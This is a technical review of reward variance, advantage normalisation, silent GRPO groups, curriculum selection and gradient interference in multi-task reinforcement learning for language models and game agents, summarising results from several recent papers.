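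The choice of optimiser also matters. Adam, a widely used optimiser, adjusts the step for each parameter according to the recent size of its gradients. On a set of 12 Atari games, *Return-based Scaling* (2021) found that Adam brought most updates to a similar size, except when the losses were small. This can protect an agent that trains on one game with large rewards, but Adam cannot rebalance games within a single batch because it receives only their combined gradient.

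### Rescaling in language-model training

Language models face the same imbalance when they train on several kinds of task. Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem half the time, so its rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5. On another task, it marks an object in an image and scores between 0.6 and 0.7 for accuracy, so the standard deviation is at most 0.05. Subtracting the group mean leaves the spread of the mathematics advantages at least ten times as large.

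GRPO corrects for this by dividing by each group's standard deviation, a step that Dr. GRPO omits. *OneThinker* (2025), which describes an image and video model, warns that without this step, tasks with sparse rewards such as mathematics dominate training. But dividing by each group's standard deviation distorts the balance between prompts within a task. *OneThinker* therefore divides by a running average of the standard deviation for each task, which puts the tasks on a similar scale without scaling each prompt separately.

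*GoLongRL* (2026), on training models to handle long texts, argues that the standard deviation the algorithm divides by should measure only the variation between responses to the same prompt. Pooling all the rewards for a task would also include differences in difficulty between prompts, which subtracting the group means has already removed. If half of a task's prompts have a 90% success rate and the other half have a 10% success rate, the standard deviation is 0.3 within prompts but 0.5 when pooled. Dividing by the pooled figure would make this task's updates 40% smaller just because some of its prompts are easy and others hard.

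*MedGRPO* (2025), which works on medical video, passes the scores from each dataset and task through an S-shaped curve before applying GRPO, so that a median performance always gets a reward of 0.5. But in standard GRPO, adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. Matching the medians therefore has no effect by itself, and any benefit must come from the curve stretching some differences between responses more than others.

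In *AgentRL*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested normalisation by task on language models that act over many steps. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on five tasks, including online shopping, database queries and a text-based household game. For each task, they rescaled the advantages of all its tokens in a batch to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The model's success rate averaged 67.7% across the tasks. They also trained five separate models on one task each, and the average was 67.8% when they took the best score from any of these models on each task. Training on all five tasks together therefore gave almost the same final performance, although the amount of training may have differed.

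It is less clear how much of this was due to the normalisation. In a separate set of runs, the full method averaged 65.0%. The average was 60.7% without another feature, which lets older versions of the model choose some of the actions, and 59.4% in the results for removing normalisation. Normalisation added 5.6 points if the researchers removed one feature at a time, but only 1.3 if they removed it in addition to the other feature.

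Putting tasks on the same scale does not make them equally easy to learn. *Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that normalising by task ignores differences between tasks in how much the model is still exploring and how far its policy has developed. Corrado and colleagues found a similar limit with six simulated robots, using normalisation by task in every run. One, a four-legged walker, learned only when the algorithm gave it 40% to 70% of the samples for the first 50 million steps. It made no progress under other ways of choosing tasks, which gave it a smaller share.

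## Within-task variance as the learning signal

GRPO's group baseline removes differences in average reward between prompts, leaving only the differences between attempts at the same prompt. If a task is so hard that every attempt fails, all the attempts get the same reward and the agent learns nothing from them. The problem here is too little variance in reward, which is the opposite of the failure in the variance argument.

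### Why low variance means a small gradient

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that the expected gradient for a prompt is small whenever the model's rewards on that prompt barely vary. Let V(*x*) be the model's expected reward on prompt *x*, with all rewards between −1 and 1. Then

‖∇V(*x*)‖ ≤ 6 L γ(*x*) · STD(*x*)^(2/3)

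Here STD(*x*) is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's responses to *x*, and L is the response length in tokens. The factor γ(*x*) is the most the network's raw next-token scores can change per unit change in the parameters. If the standard deviation falls by a factor of 1,000 and the other factors stay the same, the upper limit on the gradient falls by a factor of 100.

This follows from the policy gradient formula, which is ∇V = E[(R − V) ∇log π] with V as the baseline. If every response earns nearly the same reward, R − V is close to zero for all of them, and so is the gradient. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gradient's size is at most √2 L γ(*x*) · STD(*x*), which is tighter than the theorem's bound for rewards in this range.

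Low reward variance guarantees a small gradient whatever the average reward, so a model that gets the same mediocre score on every response learns as little as one that always fails. But high variance does not guarantee a large gradient, as the lottery example showed.

Two common remedies for weak gradients do not help here. More samples improve the estimate of the gradient, but the true gradient is still small. The Adam optimiser rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so prompts with varied rewards still dominate the update. Supervised training avoids the problem because it raises the probability of a given correct answer, however unlikely the model was to produce it.

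### Tests with sampled and exact gradients

Razin and colleagues looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small language models GPT-2 and T5-base. They sampled ten responses to each prompt before training. In three of the seven datasets, the responses to many prompts earned low rewards that barely varied. In one of these, NarrativeQA, the model is supposed to answer questions about a text. The pretrained model often continued the text instead, so nearly all its responses earned the same low reward.

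Reinforcement learning changed the rewards on low-variance prompts less than on others. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between the initial standard deviation of a prompt's reward and the later change in its average reward was 0.48 with reinforcement learning and 0.05 with supervised training. Reinforcement learning also did worse relative to supervised training on datasets where low-variance prompts were more common.

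These correlations do not rule out that the model simply needed more attempts to find good responses. The researchers therefore built classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could compute the exact gradient. They first trained each network to spread its probability over several labels per example, then rewarded only one label. For some examples, the network had not learned to give the rewarded label, so almost every answer it gave earned −1. Reinforcement learning made very slow progress on these examples, while supervised training learned them quickly. Because the gradient was exact, gradient noise cannot explain the difference.

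For a simplified linear model, they also prove that reinforcement learning takes time at least proportional to 1/STD², while supervised training takes time at most proportional to ln(1/STD). If the standard deviation falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the lower bound for reinforcement learning grows 100-fold, while the upper bound for supervised training doubles.

They then tried several remedies on NarrativeQA, with three settings for each of the common ones.

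| Training on NarrativeQA | Average reward on training prompts |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, default settings | 0.101 |
| Best result with a higher learning rate | 0.053 |
| Best result with more random sampling | 0.077 |
| Best result with a bonus for unpredictability | 0.080 |
| Supervised training, then reinforcement learning | 0.537 |

Increasing randomness makes responses more varied, but random text is rarely a good answer. A little supervised training helped. With 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual supervised steps, the model went on to reach 96% of the reward it achieved after full supervised training.

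Supervised training also teaches the task directly, so the final reward does not prove that restoring variance helped. But this is more likely given that supervised training greatly reduced the number of low-variance prompts, and the reinforcement learning stage then added roughly 5 to 18 times as much reward as it did without supervised training. GPT-2 and T5-base are tiny by current standards, so these experiments are better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is today.

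### How a GRPO group turns variance into an update

For pass-or-fail rewards, the size of a GRPO update depends directly on how much the attempts disagree. Suppose *k* of the G responses to a prompt are correct. The mean reward is μ = *k*/G, and the standard deviation is σ = √(μ(1 − μ)). Each correct response has an advantage of (1 − μ)/σ, and each wrong one has −μ/σ. Let *s*₊ be the average of ∇log π over the correct responses and *s*₋ the average over the wrong ones. The average update over the group is

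*g* = μ · ((1 − μ)/σ) · *s*₊ − (1 − μ) · (μ/σ) · *s*₋ = (μ(1 − μ)/σ)(*s*₊ − *s*₋) = σ(*s*₊ − *s*₋)

The last step uses σ² = μ(1 − μ). Bay and Yearick call this the *group-standard-deviation identity*. The update moves the policy towards correct responses and away from wrong ones, and σ multiplies the size of the move. For a group of eight, σ is 0.5 with four correct responses, 0.33 with one, and 0 with none. Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by σ, multiplies by σ² instead, so a group with one correct response gets a multiplier of 0.11, compared with 0.25 for a group with four.

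The identity applies to the first update on a fresh batch, before PPO-style limits take effect, and leaves out the penalty for drifting from a reference model. The size of the update depends on how far apart *s*₊ and *s*₋ are as well as on σ, although Bay and Yearick describe σ as the size of the update. A large σ does not show that the update is useful, since σ is also large when a fair lottery decides the reward.

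### Silent groups

If a model solves a prompt with probability *p*, all G attempts succeed with probability *p*^G and all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^G. The probability of a silent group is therefore

P(silent) = *p*^G + (1 − *p*)^G

The lever example shows how reward variance relates to gradient noise. Suppose one lever always pays 1 and the other never pays, and the agent picks the paying lever with probability *p*. With *p* as the baseline, the reward variance and the true gradient both equal *p*(1 − *p*). The variance of a single gradient sample is *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 2*p*)². The last column gives the number of attempts that must be averaged to reduce the standard error of the gradient estimate to half the size of the true gradient.

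| Success rate | Reward variance | Silent groups of eight | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.8% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 43% | 29 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 66% | 69 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 92% | 389 |

When the success rate falls from 50% to 1%, the reward variance falls by a factor of 25, yet the agent needs hundreds of times as many attempts. This contradicts the third premise of the variance argument, that more variable rewards require more samples. The number of samples needed depends on the noise relative to the true gradient, and that ratio rises as success becomes rare.

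Missing rewards and noisy gradients can therefore occur together. An agent that succeeds once in 100 attempts usually gets no reward in a small batch, and when it does get one, the update depends heavily on that single attempt. More attempts would help this agent, but not one that never succeeds.

Bay and Yearick estimated how common silent groups are using Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems that records how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. They calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be silent, falling to 32% for groups of 16 and 17% for groups of 64. These figures include groups where every attempt succeeds, so the 44% is not the share of problems that are too hard. The model solved 7.2% of the problems in all 64 attempts and 4.0% in none. The 44% is also for one fixed model, whereas success rates change during training.

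Using a model with one parameter per prompt, Bay and Yearick also calculate how large a group GRPO needs for its expected update to reach 95% of the value it would have with an unlimited group. It needs 11 attempts at a success rate of 50%, 36 at 10% and 69 at 5%. With eight attempts, the expected update for a prompt with a 5% success rate reaches only 54% of that value. The shortfall comes from GRPO's division by σ. In Dr. GRPO, the expected update is (G − 1)/G times the true gradient at any success rate, although on hard prompts all of it comes from a small share of the groups.

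### Hard prompts that improve slowly

Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, report that models often fail to learn a prompt even with enough successful attempts, so silent groups are not the only obstacle. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as those from an automatic answer checker.) They trained models on mathematics problems and called a problem hard if the model initially solved it less than 10% of the time. They called a hard problem "unlearnable" if the success rate was still below 10% after training, even though at least one attempt had earned a reward. In their smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, 30.2% of the hard problems were unlearnable in all three training runs.

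Chen and colleagues tested whether successes were just too rare by giving every problem one correct and seven wrong responses per group, reusing stored correct responses where necessary. The unlearnable problems still lagged behind. Groups of 64 attempts and supervised training on correct solutions did not close the gap either. They conclude that the model represents these problems badly. Their main evidence is that the gradients from correct responses to these problems have little in common with the gradients from other problems.

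Chakma and colleagues re-examined this finding in September 2026 by training the same 0.5-billion-parameter model five times on 1,023 prompts. They found that the "unlearnable" prompts do improve, but about a third as fast as the learnable ones.

| Prompts | Reward gained per 100 training steps | Steps with a usable group, per run |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.380 | 5.26 |
| Hard but learnable | 0.112 | 3.13 |
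| "Unlearnable" | 0.042 | 2.14 |

The slow prompts had 68% as many usable groups as the learnable ones but improved only 38% as fast. If improvement were proportional to the number of usable groups, having fewer of them would explain only part of the gap. Of the 156 slow prompts, 35 had at least as many usable groups as the average learnable prompt and still improved slowly. Dividing by the standard deviation did not explain the rest, since it scaled up updates on the slow prompts about 17% more than on easy ones.

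Chakma and colleagues also found a flaw in the gradient evidence. Slow prompts had a median of 8 correct responses for estimating a gradient, while easy prompts had 65. Having fewer responses makes the estimates noisier, so they look less alike. Originally, the gradients of easy prompts were 2.33 times as similar to one another as those of slow prompts. With 11 correct responses per prompt, the ratio fell to 1.54. Only 28 of the 71 slow prompts had enough correct responses for this comparison, and those were probably the easier ones. The explanation is weaker than it seemed but still possible, and the cause of the slow learning remains unresolved.

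The rewarded responses may have contained little worth learning, but the researchers could not test this because they had not saved the training responses. Other studies offer some support. When Chen and colleagues asked another language model to rate the reasoning in correct responses, it gave lower scores to those for unlearnable problems. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a response to a geometry problem that consisted of the correct answer, 40, with no reasoning. Researchers in that study trained models on one problem at a time, using ten problems from each level of difficulty. Training on a hard problem sometimes helped, but it often made the model sharply worse on other problems.

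GRPO gives such lucky answers a lot of weight. A single success in a group of eight has an advantage of +2.65, compared with +1 for each success when half the group succeeds. The earlier split between skill and luck counts this reward as skill because the response determined it, but answering 40 works on only one problem. Within-task variance is necessary for learning a task, but it does not guarantee that what the model learns will transfer.

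### Replacing silent groups

The simplest remedy is to discard silent groups and draw new prompts until the batch is full, as in the RLVE experiments. *DAPO* (2025) introduced this step as "dynamic sampling", with 16 responses to each prompt. When it was added last, after several other changes to GRPO, a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 42% to 50%. *DAPO* used the step mainly to deal with prompts that the model had already mastered. As training went on, a growing share of groups were entirely correct, which left fewer useful prompts in each batch and made the gradient noisier. The improvement therefore shows that silent groups hurt training, but it isn't evidence that the tasks were too hard.

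*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found no gain in accuracy from dynamic sampling with groups of eight. It describes the algorithm as removing individual correct responses, whereas DAPO discards whole groups, so the result may not apply to the original method.

DAPO has to generate a group of responses before it can tell that they all earn the same reward. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DEPO, which avoids much of this computation by having a small text model read each problem and estimate the main model's current success rate in advance. For the first 100 steps, the small model learns from the results of ordinary GRPO training without filtering any problems. After that, the main model attempts only problems with a predicted success rate between 20% and 80%, and the small model continues to learn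 from the results. The researchers compared the methods by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each for 1,000 steps, using the same batch size.

| Method | Average accuracy on five benchmarks | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.9% | 528 |
| DAPO | 39.8% | 905 |
| DEPO | 39.4% | 530 |
| DEPO with DAPO's other changes | 40.3% | 530 |

DEPO generated responses 1.86 times as fast as DAPO. Comparing GRPO with DEPO is the most informative, because the two used almost the same compute and differed only in the choice of problems. Choosing problems of medium difficulty added 1.5 points. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gain ranged from 0.3 to 1.5 points across three datasets and was smallest on the dataset where most problems already suited the model.

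These results fit the view that varied rewards within a task are useful, since both methods select for them. But the gains from choosing problems in advance were modest, and neither experiment varied task complexity. The results also do not show that groups with identical rewards can make test performance peak and then fall.

### Choosing levels at the edge of the agent's ability

Agents in games and simulators usually learn with a critic instead of groups, but the same problem arises. If an agent always fails on a level, the critic learns to predict failure, and the advantages shrink to zero. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2021), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, use this to decide which levels to repeat:

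1. After each episode, the program gives the level a score equal to the average size of the advantage estimates, ignoring their signs.
2. It ranks all the levels the agent has played by their latest scores.
3. For the next episode, it picks either a new level or an old one, favouring old levels with high scores.
4. It also favours levels that the agent has not played for a long time, because their scores may be out of date.

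Levels that the agent has begun to solve get high scores, while levels it has mastered or cannot yet solve at all get low ones, because the critic predicts their outcomes well. On Procgen, with the standard 200 training levels, this method significantly improved test returns in 10 of the 16 games compared with choosing levels at random, and raised the average normalised return by 28%. In two maze environments, training moved from easy levels to harder ones without any information about their difficulty. In the harder environment, this shift began after about 4,000 updates.

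Both methods used the same set of levels, so the gain came from how often the agent played each one. The method also favours levels whose returns the critic predicts badly, which should have made learning worse if unpredictable rewards were harmful in general. However, like learnability, the score does not separate skill from luck, so the method could waste time on levels whose outcomes are decided by chance.

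Rutherford and colleagues tested two scores that later versions of this method use to estimate regret. Across 2,500 navigation levels with evenly spread success rates, one score had no correlation with learnability, *p*(1 − *p*), and the other had only a weak one. As a result, agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. The researchers blame the critic's poor predictions in an environment where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. They did not test the original score.

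Their own method uses success rates, so it does not need an accurate critic. By default, the agent plays 5,000 random levels, and the program keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. For the next 50 updates, half the training levels come from this set and half are new random ones. Then the search repeats. To test robustness, they drew 10,000 solvable levels and scored each agent on the ones where it did worst. Agents trained with this method did significantly better than the others, which suggests that training on partly solved levels need not hurt performance on the hardest ones. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still uses *p*(1 − *p*) to select levels.

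GRPO's σ estimates the square root of this score, so choosing levels by learnability directs training to tasks where a group-based algorithm would make its largest updates.

Other methods change the tasks themselves as the agent improves. Automatic domain randomisation, which OpenAI developed in 2019 to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube, starts with a single setting of the simulator. It gives each property, such as friction, its own range, which it widens when the policy does well at the edge of the range and narrows when the policy does badly there. RLVE raises the complexity of its problems by a similar rule. Both methods let complexity grow only as fast as the agent can handle, so a decline seen at high complexity with a fixed set of tasks may not occur with an adaptive one.

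Adaptive selection changes how often the agent meets each situation, which can produce worse policies when the situation involves chance that the agent cannot observe. The thesis *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) analyses this problem. Suppose a hidden trap is equally likely to be on the left or the right, but the program selects more levels with the trap on the left. The agent may learn to go right every time, even if avoiding both paths would be safest with even odds.

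### Giving partial credit

When every response in a group receives the same reward, a denser reward can provide a learning signal without changing the task. Suppose four responses to a medical question all fail a strict pass-or-fail check, but they meet two, three, three and five of six criteria. If each criterion earns one point, the rewards differ, and the model can learn to prefer the response that met five. Partial credit raises the within-task variance from zero, so if it improves learning, the original problem was too little variance.

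Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model with rewards that gave partial credit. A larger model judged each response against a list of criteria, and a formula combined the results into a reward for GRPO. Accuracy on 500 heart-related test questions rose from 0.362 to 0.502. The improvement cannot be attributed to partial credit alone, because the trained model had also received supervised training and the main comparison is with the original model rather than with one trained on pass-or-fail rewards.

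Chen and colleagues cite more direct evidence from earlier work, in which models initially never solved some tasks but learned them once the rewards were fine-grained enough. But partial credit does not always provide useful variance. Rewards also differ when a judge scores inconsistently, and the model would then learn from the judge's errors.

### The tasks that filtering leaves out

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that DAPO's filter biases training towards problems of medium difficulty. Suppose half of the prompts have a success rate of 50% and the other half 1%. With groups of eight, about 99% of groups from the easier prompts pass the filter, but only 8% from the hard prompts do. The hard prompts then make up about 7% of the batch, although they may be the tasks the engineer most wants the model to solve.

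Ordinary GRPO has the same bias, since a group whose rewards are all equal gives no update whether or not the algorithm discards it. In the example, hard prompts supply 7% of the useful groups under both algorithms. DAPO replaces the discarded groups with useful groups from new prompts, in the same proportion, so each batch contains nearly twice as many useful groups from hard prompts but takes more compute.

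The objection applies more strongly to methods that skip a task before the model attempts it. DEPO discards a problem with a predicted success rate of 10%, although 57% of groups of eight attempts would be useful. Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy peaked when their filter removed about 41% of problems and fell when it removed more. Sampling by learnability can also miss hard levels. A level with a 5% success rate produces no success in ten attempts 60% of the time, and then gets the same score as an impossible level.

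*Reinforce-Ada* instead varies the number of attempts, making more on hard prompts so that a success is more likely. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps DAPO's filter but gives extra weight to rare correct answers on hard prompts. Extra weight cannot help when no attempt succeeds, and it also gives lucky guesses more influence. Extra attempts take a lot of compute, since a task with a 1% success rate needs 100 attempts per success on average.

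Leaving out some hard problems can improve training. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, models trained on easy and medium problems did better than models trained on the full dataset, which also included hard problems that the original model failed to solve in eight attempts. Harder problems were still useful if the model could sometimes solve them. Performance almost always improved when the researchers extended the training set from problems solved within two attempts to those solved within four or eight.

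A few attempts are not enough to identify those problems reliably. Chakma and colleagues estimate that two lists of hard prompts from the same model, based on eight attempts per prompt, would overlap by only 0.63, and that an overlap of 0.90 would take 242 attempts. In their experiment, 218 prompts were never rewarded in at least one of the five training runs, yet the model solved 116 of them at least once in a later test with 128 attempts each. Removing such prompts permanently would discard many tasks the model can sometimes solve, so a filter needs to retest them as training continues.

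## Other causes of the stall

The fourth premise of the variance argument is that, with a fixed training budget, noisy rewards eventually reduce transfer more than richer tasks improve it. A peak in transfer followed by a decline does not establish this, because other problems also grow as tasks get richer, and they could produce the same curve even if rewards were no noisier. The agent may get too little practice on each task, or learning one task may make it worse at another. It may learn what the tasks have in common but not what each one requires. The training tasks may also stop resembling the test.

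### Too little practice on each task

With a fixed training budget, adding tasks leaves fewer problems for each one. A budget of 7,680 problems provides 384 for each of 20 tasks, but only 48 for each of 160. An agent that needs 200 problems to learn a task would learn all 20 tasks in the first case and none of the 160 in the second, even with perfect gradient estimates.

Dividing the budget is not always harmful. When Sancaktar and colleagues split 20,000 programming problems among four kinds, the model improved at mathematics and was competitive on a coding benchmark with a model trained on 25,000 real contest problems.

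In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) assembled a much wider range of environments, 200 in all. Each is a program that generates one kind of puzzle or game and presents it as images. Some require a single answer, such as the size of the largest island on a map. Others are games with many moves, such as crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole. They set aside 30 environments for testing and used GRPO, with 16 attempts per problem, to train a 4-billion-parameter model that reads images and text.

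The first experiment kept the total at 7,680 training problems while increasing the number of environments. Performance rose and fell irregularly, which could have been because each environment had fewer problems. The follow-up therefore used 256 problems per environment, so the total grew with the number of environments and reached 40,960 for 160 environments.

| Test | Best success rate | Success rate after training on 160 environments |
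|---|---|---|
| New problems from familiar environments | 66.3%, with 40 environments | 42.1% |
| Problems from unseen environments | 36.4%, with 60 environments | 23.6% |

The familiar environments in the fixed-budget experiment were the 20 in the smallest training set, which every larger set also included. If the follow-up used the same test, the model trained on 160 environments had as much practice on those 20 as the model trained on 40, yet it scored 24 points lower. Zhu and colleagues do not report how much scores vary between training runs. The choice of test problems adds only about one point of error, since the test includes 100 from each environment.

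The follow-up rules out the simplest explanation, that large sets fail only because a fixed number of problems is divided among more environments. But 256 problems per environment may still be too few, since an environment may need more practice when the model is learning 159 others. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some environments may not be fully trained. The run with 160 environments also used four times as many problems as the run with 40, so instability that builds up over long training could have contributed to the stall.

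Noise from differences in average reward between environments is unlikely to have caused the stall, because GRPO computes a separate baseline for each problem. Noise within environments could still be a cause. Zhu and colleagues measured neither reward variance nor gradient noise.

Another of their comparisons suggests that too little practice in each environment explains part of the shortfall. They trained the model on all 170 available environments with both budgets, and on 30 that they selected for variety and compatibility. These 30 are the familiar environments in this comparison. Scores are success rates for single-answer environments and a normalised return for games.

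| Training set | Problems per environment | Familiar, single answer | Familiar, games | Unseen, single answer | Unseen, games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13.1 | 11.9 | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| All 170 | About 45 | 25.4 | 19.8 | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| All 170 | 256 | 33.1 | 20.6 | 20.5 | 9.8 |
| Selected 30 | 256 | 37.7 | 25.4 | 21.0 | 12.2 |

More training improved every score for the model trained on 170 environments, but it didn't fully close the gap with the model trained on the selected set. Too little training explained most of the gap on unseen single-answer environments, where more training closed 2.9 of 3.4 points. It explained very little of the gap on familiar games, where more training closed only 0.8 of 5.6 points.

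These scores are hard to reconcile with the earlier curve. The model trained on the selected set averages about 18% across the 30 unseen environments, half the curve's peak of 36.4%. The paper says that all its results for unseen environments come from the same 30, and it does not explain the difference. Comparisons within an experiment are therefore safer than comparisons between experiments.

### When learning one task harms another

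*Interference* occurs when an update that helps on one task harms performance on another. In *Gym-V* (2026), one of the sources of Zhu and colleagues' environments, a model trained to cross the frozen lake became worse at 2048, a game about sliding and merging numbered tiles. *Gym-V* attributes this to cautious navigation habits that are wrong for 2048.

Gradients show when interference is likely. Let *g*ᵢ and *g*ⱼ be the gradients of expected reward on tasks *i* and *j*. If the algorithm takes a small step of size η along *g*ⱼ, then

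change in expected reward on task *i* ≈ η *g*ᵢ · *g*ⱼ

Whether a step that improves task *j* also improves task *i* depends on the angle between their gradients, which researchers usually measure by cosine similarity, a number from −1 to 1. If the similarity is negative, the step makes task *i* worse. This interference would occur even with exact gradients, so it is different from gradient noise. The two can occur together, however, because tasks that call for different updates also add gradient noise.

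To look for interference, Zhu and colleagues made a text version and an image version of each of six environments, with the same rules in both. For each version, they trained six models on one environment each and a seventh on all six.

| Version | Average accuracy, one model per environment | Average accuracy, one model for all six | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 70.4% | 69.5% | 1.3% |
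| Images | 48.4% | 43.2% | 10.7% |

The rules are identical, so conflict between them cannot explain the larger drop with images. The result also fits experiments by Zeng and colleagues, who saw no decline when training on up to 256 text environments, and by Xu and colleagues, who saw performance keep rising up to 85 environments with simulated software tools.

It is less clear that interference caused the drop. Under the paper's general settings, every run used 7,680 problems, so the mixed model trained on only a sixth as many problems from each environment as the specialised models did. This may have mattered more with images, which were harder for the model. A small Sudoku puzzle also accounts for 45% of the total drop with images, with its score falling from 72.9% to 59.1%.

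The results for the specialised models are not clear evidence of interference either. Training on one environment lowered accuracy on another in 6 of 30 pairings with text, by up to 5.5 points, and in 9 of 30 with images, by up to 2.9 points. No other environment lowered accuracy on the image version of Sudoku by more than 1.7 points, and the mixed model scored 17.4 points higher on it than the untrained model. Insufficient practice therefore seems a more likely cause of the stall than interference from the other environments.

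The gradients provide better evidence. Cosine similarities between gradients from different environments were more extreme with images than with text, and several were strongly negative. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain this, because random errors in high-dimensional gradients tend to push the similarity towards zero.

Zhu and colleagues used these measurements to choose their 30 environments:

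1. They collected 40 recorded attempts at each environment from two models.
2. Another language model broke these down into the abilities they required, such as identifying a target's position. This produced a list of 72 core abilities.
3. Starting from an empty set, the program repeatedly added the environment with the highest score. The score rewards new abilities and subtracts penalties for similarity to an environment already in the set and for conflicting gradients.
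4. It stopped when the set covered all the core abilities.

Training on this set produced an average relative gain of 40.3% over the untrained model on unseen environments. Without the penalty for conflicting gradients, the program chose 34 environments and the gain fell to 2.8%, about the same as for 30 environments drawn at random from different categories. Training without the penalty still raised the score on unseen single-answer environments from 13.8 to 18.5, but it lowered the score on unseen games from 9.5 to 6.8. The size of the effect is uncertain because only ten games were unseen, but this comparison is the paper's most direct evidence that avoiding conflicting gradients helps.

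*Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) found a similar pattern when training one policy on recorded data from many robots. Across robots, the change in a robot's return from training with the others had a correlation of 0.815 with the average similarity between its gradients and theirs. Gradient conflicts became more common as the robots became more diverse and as the share of poor-quality data increased. The correlation does not prove that conflicts caused the losses, since an unusual robot might both have unusual gradients and gain little from the others' data. But the robots collected no new data during training, so a failure to find rewards through exploration cannot explain the result.

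When an agent collects its own data, interference can reinforce itself. Progress on one part of a task may produce more useful data about that part, while the same updates slow learning on another. *Ray Interference* (2019) describes how progress on some parts then stalls while others improve, and resumes later. It suggests testing this explanation by changing the network to reduce interference, or by training on data that does not depend on the current policy. If the plateaus shrink, interference was probably involved.

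### Starting with easier versions

Some of the environments may have been too hard to learn from at first. Zhu and colleagues examined 200 failed attempts and found that the main problems were misreading the image and misunderstanding how actions change the environment. Giving the untrained model a written description of the key facts in the image raised its average success on single-answer environments from 13.5% to 31.7%.

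The researchers therefore designed a curriculum that begins with small puzzles and plenty of written help. Each environment moves to larger puzzles as the model improves. Once the model can solve the largest puzzles, the program removes some of the help and returns to small ones. In the final stage, the model gets only the image and a basic description of the task. They compared this curriculum with two others, using the same 30 selected environments and the same total amount of training.

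| Curriculum | Familiar, single answer | Familiar, games | Unseen, single answer | Unseen, games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 25.4 | 21.0 | 12.2 |
| Larger puzzles as the model improves (the RLVE rule) | 39.9 | 28.2 | 21.2 | 13.7 |
| Problems with high reward variance (VCRL) | 42.5 | 30.3 | 21.6 | 12.8 |
| Larger puzzles and less written help | 45.0 | 36.2 | 22.1 | 16.8 |

The written help adds information as well as making the start easier, so the last row does not isolate the effect of ordering. VCRL favours problems where the model's attempts receive different rewards. It improved all four scores, which is further evidence that within-task variance can help.

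### More attempts at each problem

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied how to divide a fixed training budget for a language model:

total attempts = problems per batch × attempts per problem × number of updates

A budget of 409,600 attempts, with 32 problems per batch, allows 1,600 updates with 8 attempts per problem or 100 updates with 128. The researchers trained models on mathematics problems using between 8 and 2,048 attempts per problem. Most of their experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model and two sets of problems: easy ones that the model initially solved 30% to 60% of the time, and hard ones that it initially solved no more than 6.25% of the time.

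The best number of attempts per problem grew with the total budget, then levelled off. With 32 easy problems per batch, it levelled off at 512. The limit was lower for hard problems, since extra attempts at a problem the model never solves are wasted. On the easy set, changing the number of attempts per problem altered the validation reward by 9.2%, while changing the number of problems per batch altered it by only 1.9%. On the hard set, the effects were 3.1% and 2.2%, respectively.

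This preference for more attempts is surprising if each problem is considered separately. For a simplified model with only one problem, Cheng and colleagues give an upper bound on the remaining error after *t* updates with *n* attempts each, which is proportional to

A/(*nt*) + B/*t*

where A reflects gradient noise and B does not. If *nt* is fixed, the first term stays the same and the second shrinks as the number of updates grows. The best use of the budget should therefore be many updates with few attempts each. Cheng and colleagues argue that real training favours larger groups because problems interfere with one another.

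The evidence is the distribution of success rates after training with 8 or 128 attempts per problem, with the same total number of attempts. With 8, the easy problems split into a large group that the model nearly always solved and a smaller one that it almost never solved, even though it had started with some success on all of them. Progress was more even with 128. On hard problems, training with 8 concentrated the gains on a subset and left more problems completely unsolved than training with 128.

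Silent groups may explain part of this. At a success rate of 5%, 66% of groups of eight give no update, compared with about 0.1% of groups of 128. A problem whose group is silent can't counteract changes in that update that benefit other problems at its expense. More attempts per problem would then reduce the harm from interference without changing the true gradients.

The evidence for interference is indirect, however, because small groups also give noisier updates. Noise can lower a problem's success rate without any influence from other problems, for instance when penalising one wrong answer shifts probability to a more common wrong answer. Training on each problem separately, with the same group sizes, would help distinguish the two causes.

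Cheng and colleagues tested one source of noise, the error in GRPO's baseline. They compared groups of 64 attempts, groups of 256, and a hybrid that used 256 attempts to compute the baseline but only 64 of them for the update. The hybrid did about as well as groups of 64, and groups of 256 did best. They conclude that the benefit of large groups comes mainly from wider exploration.

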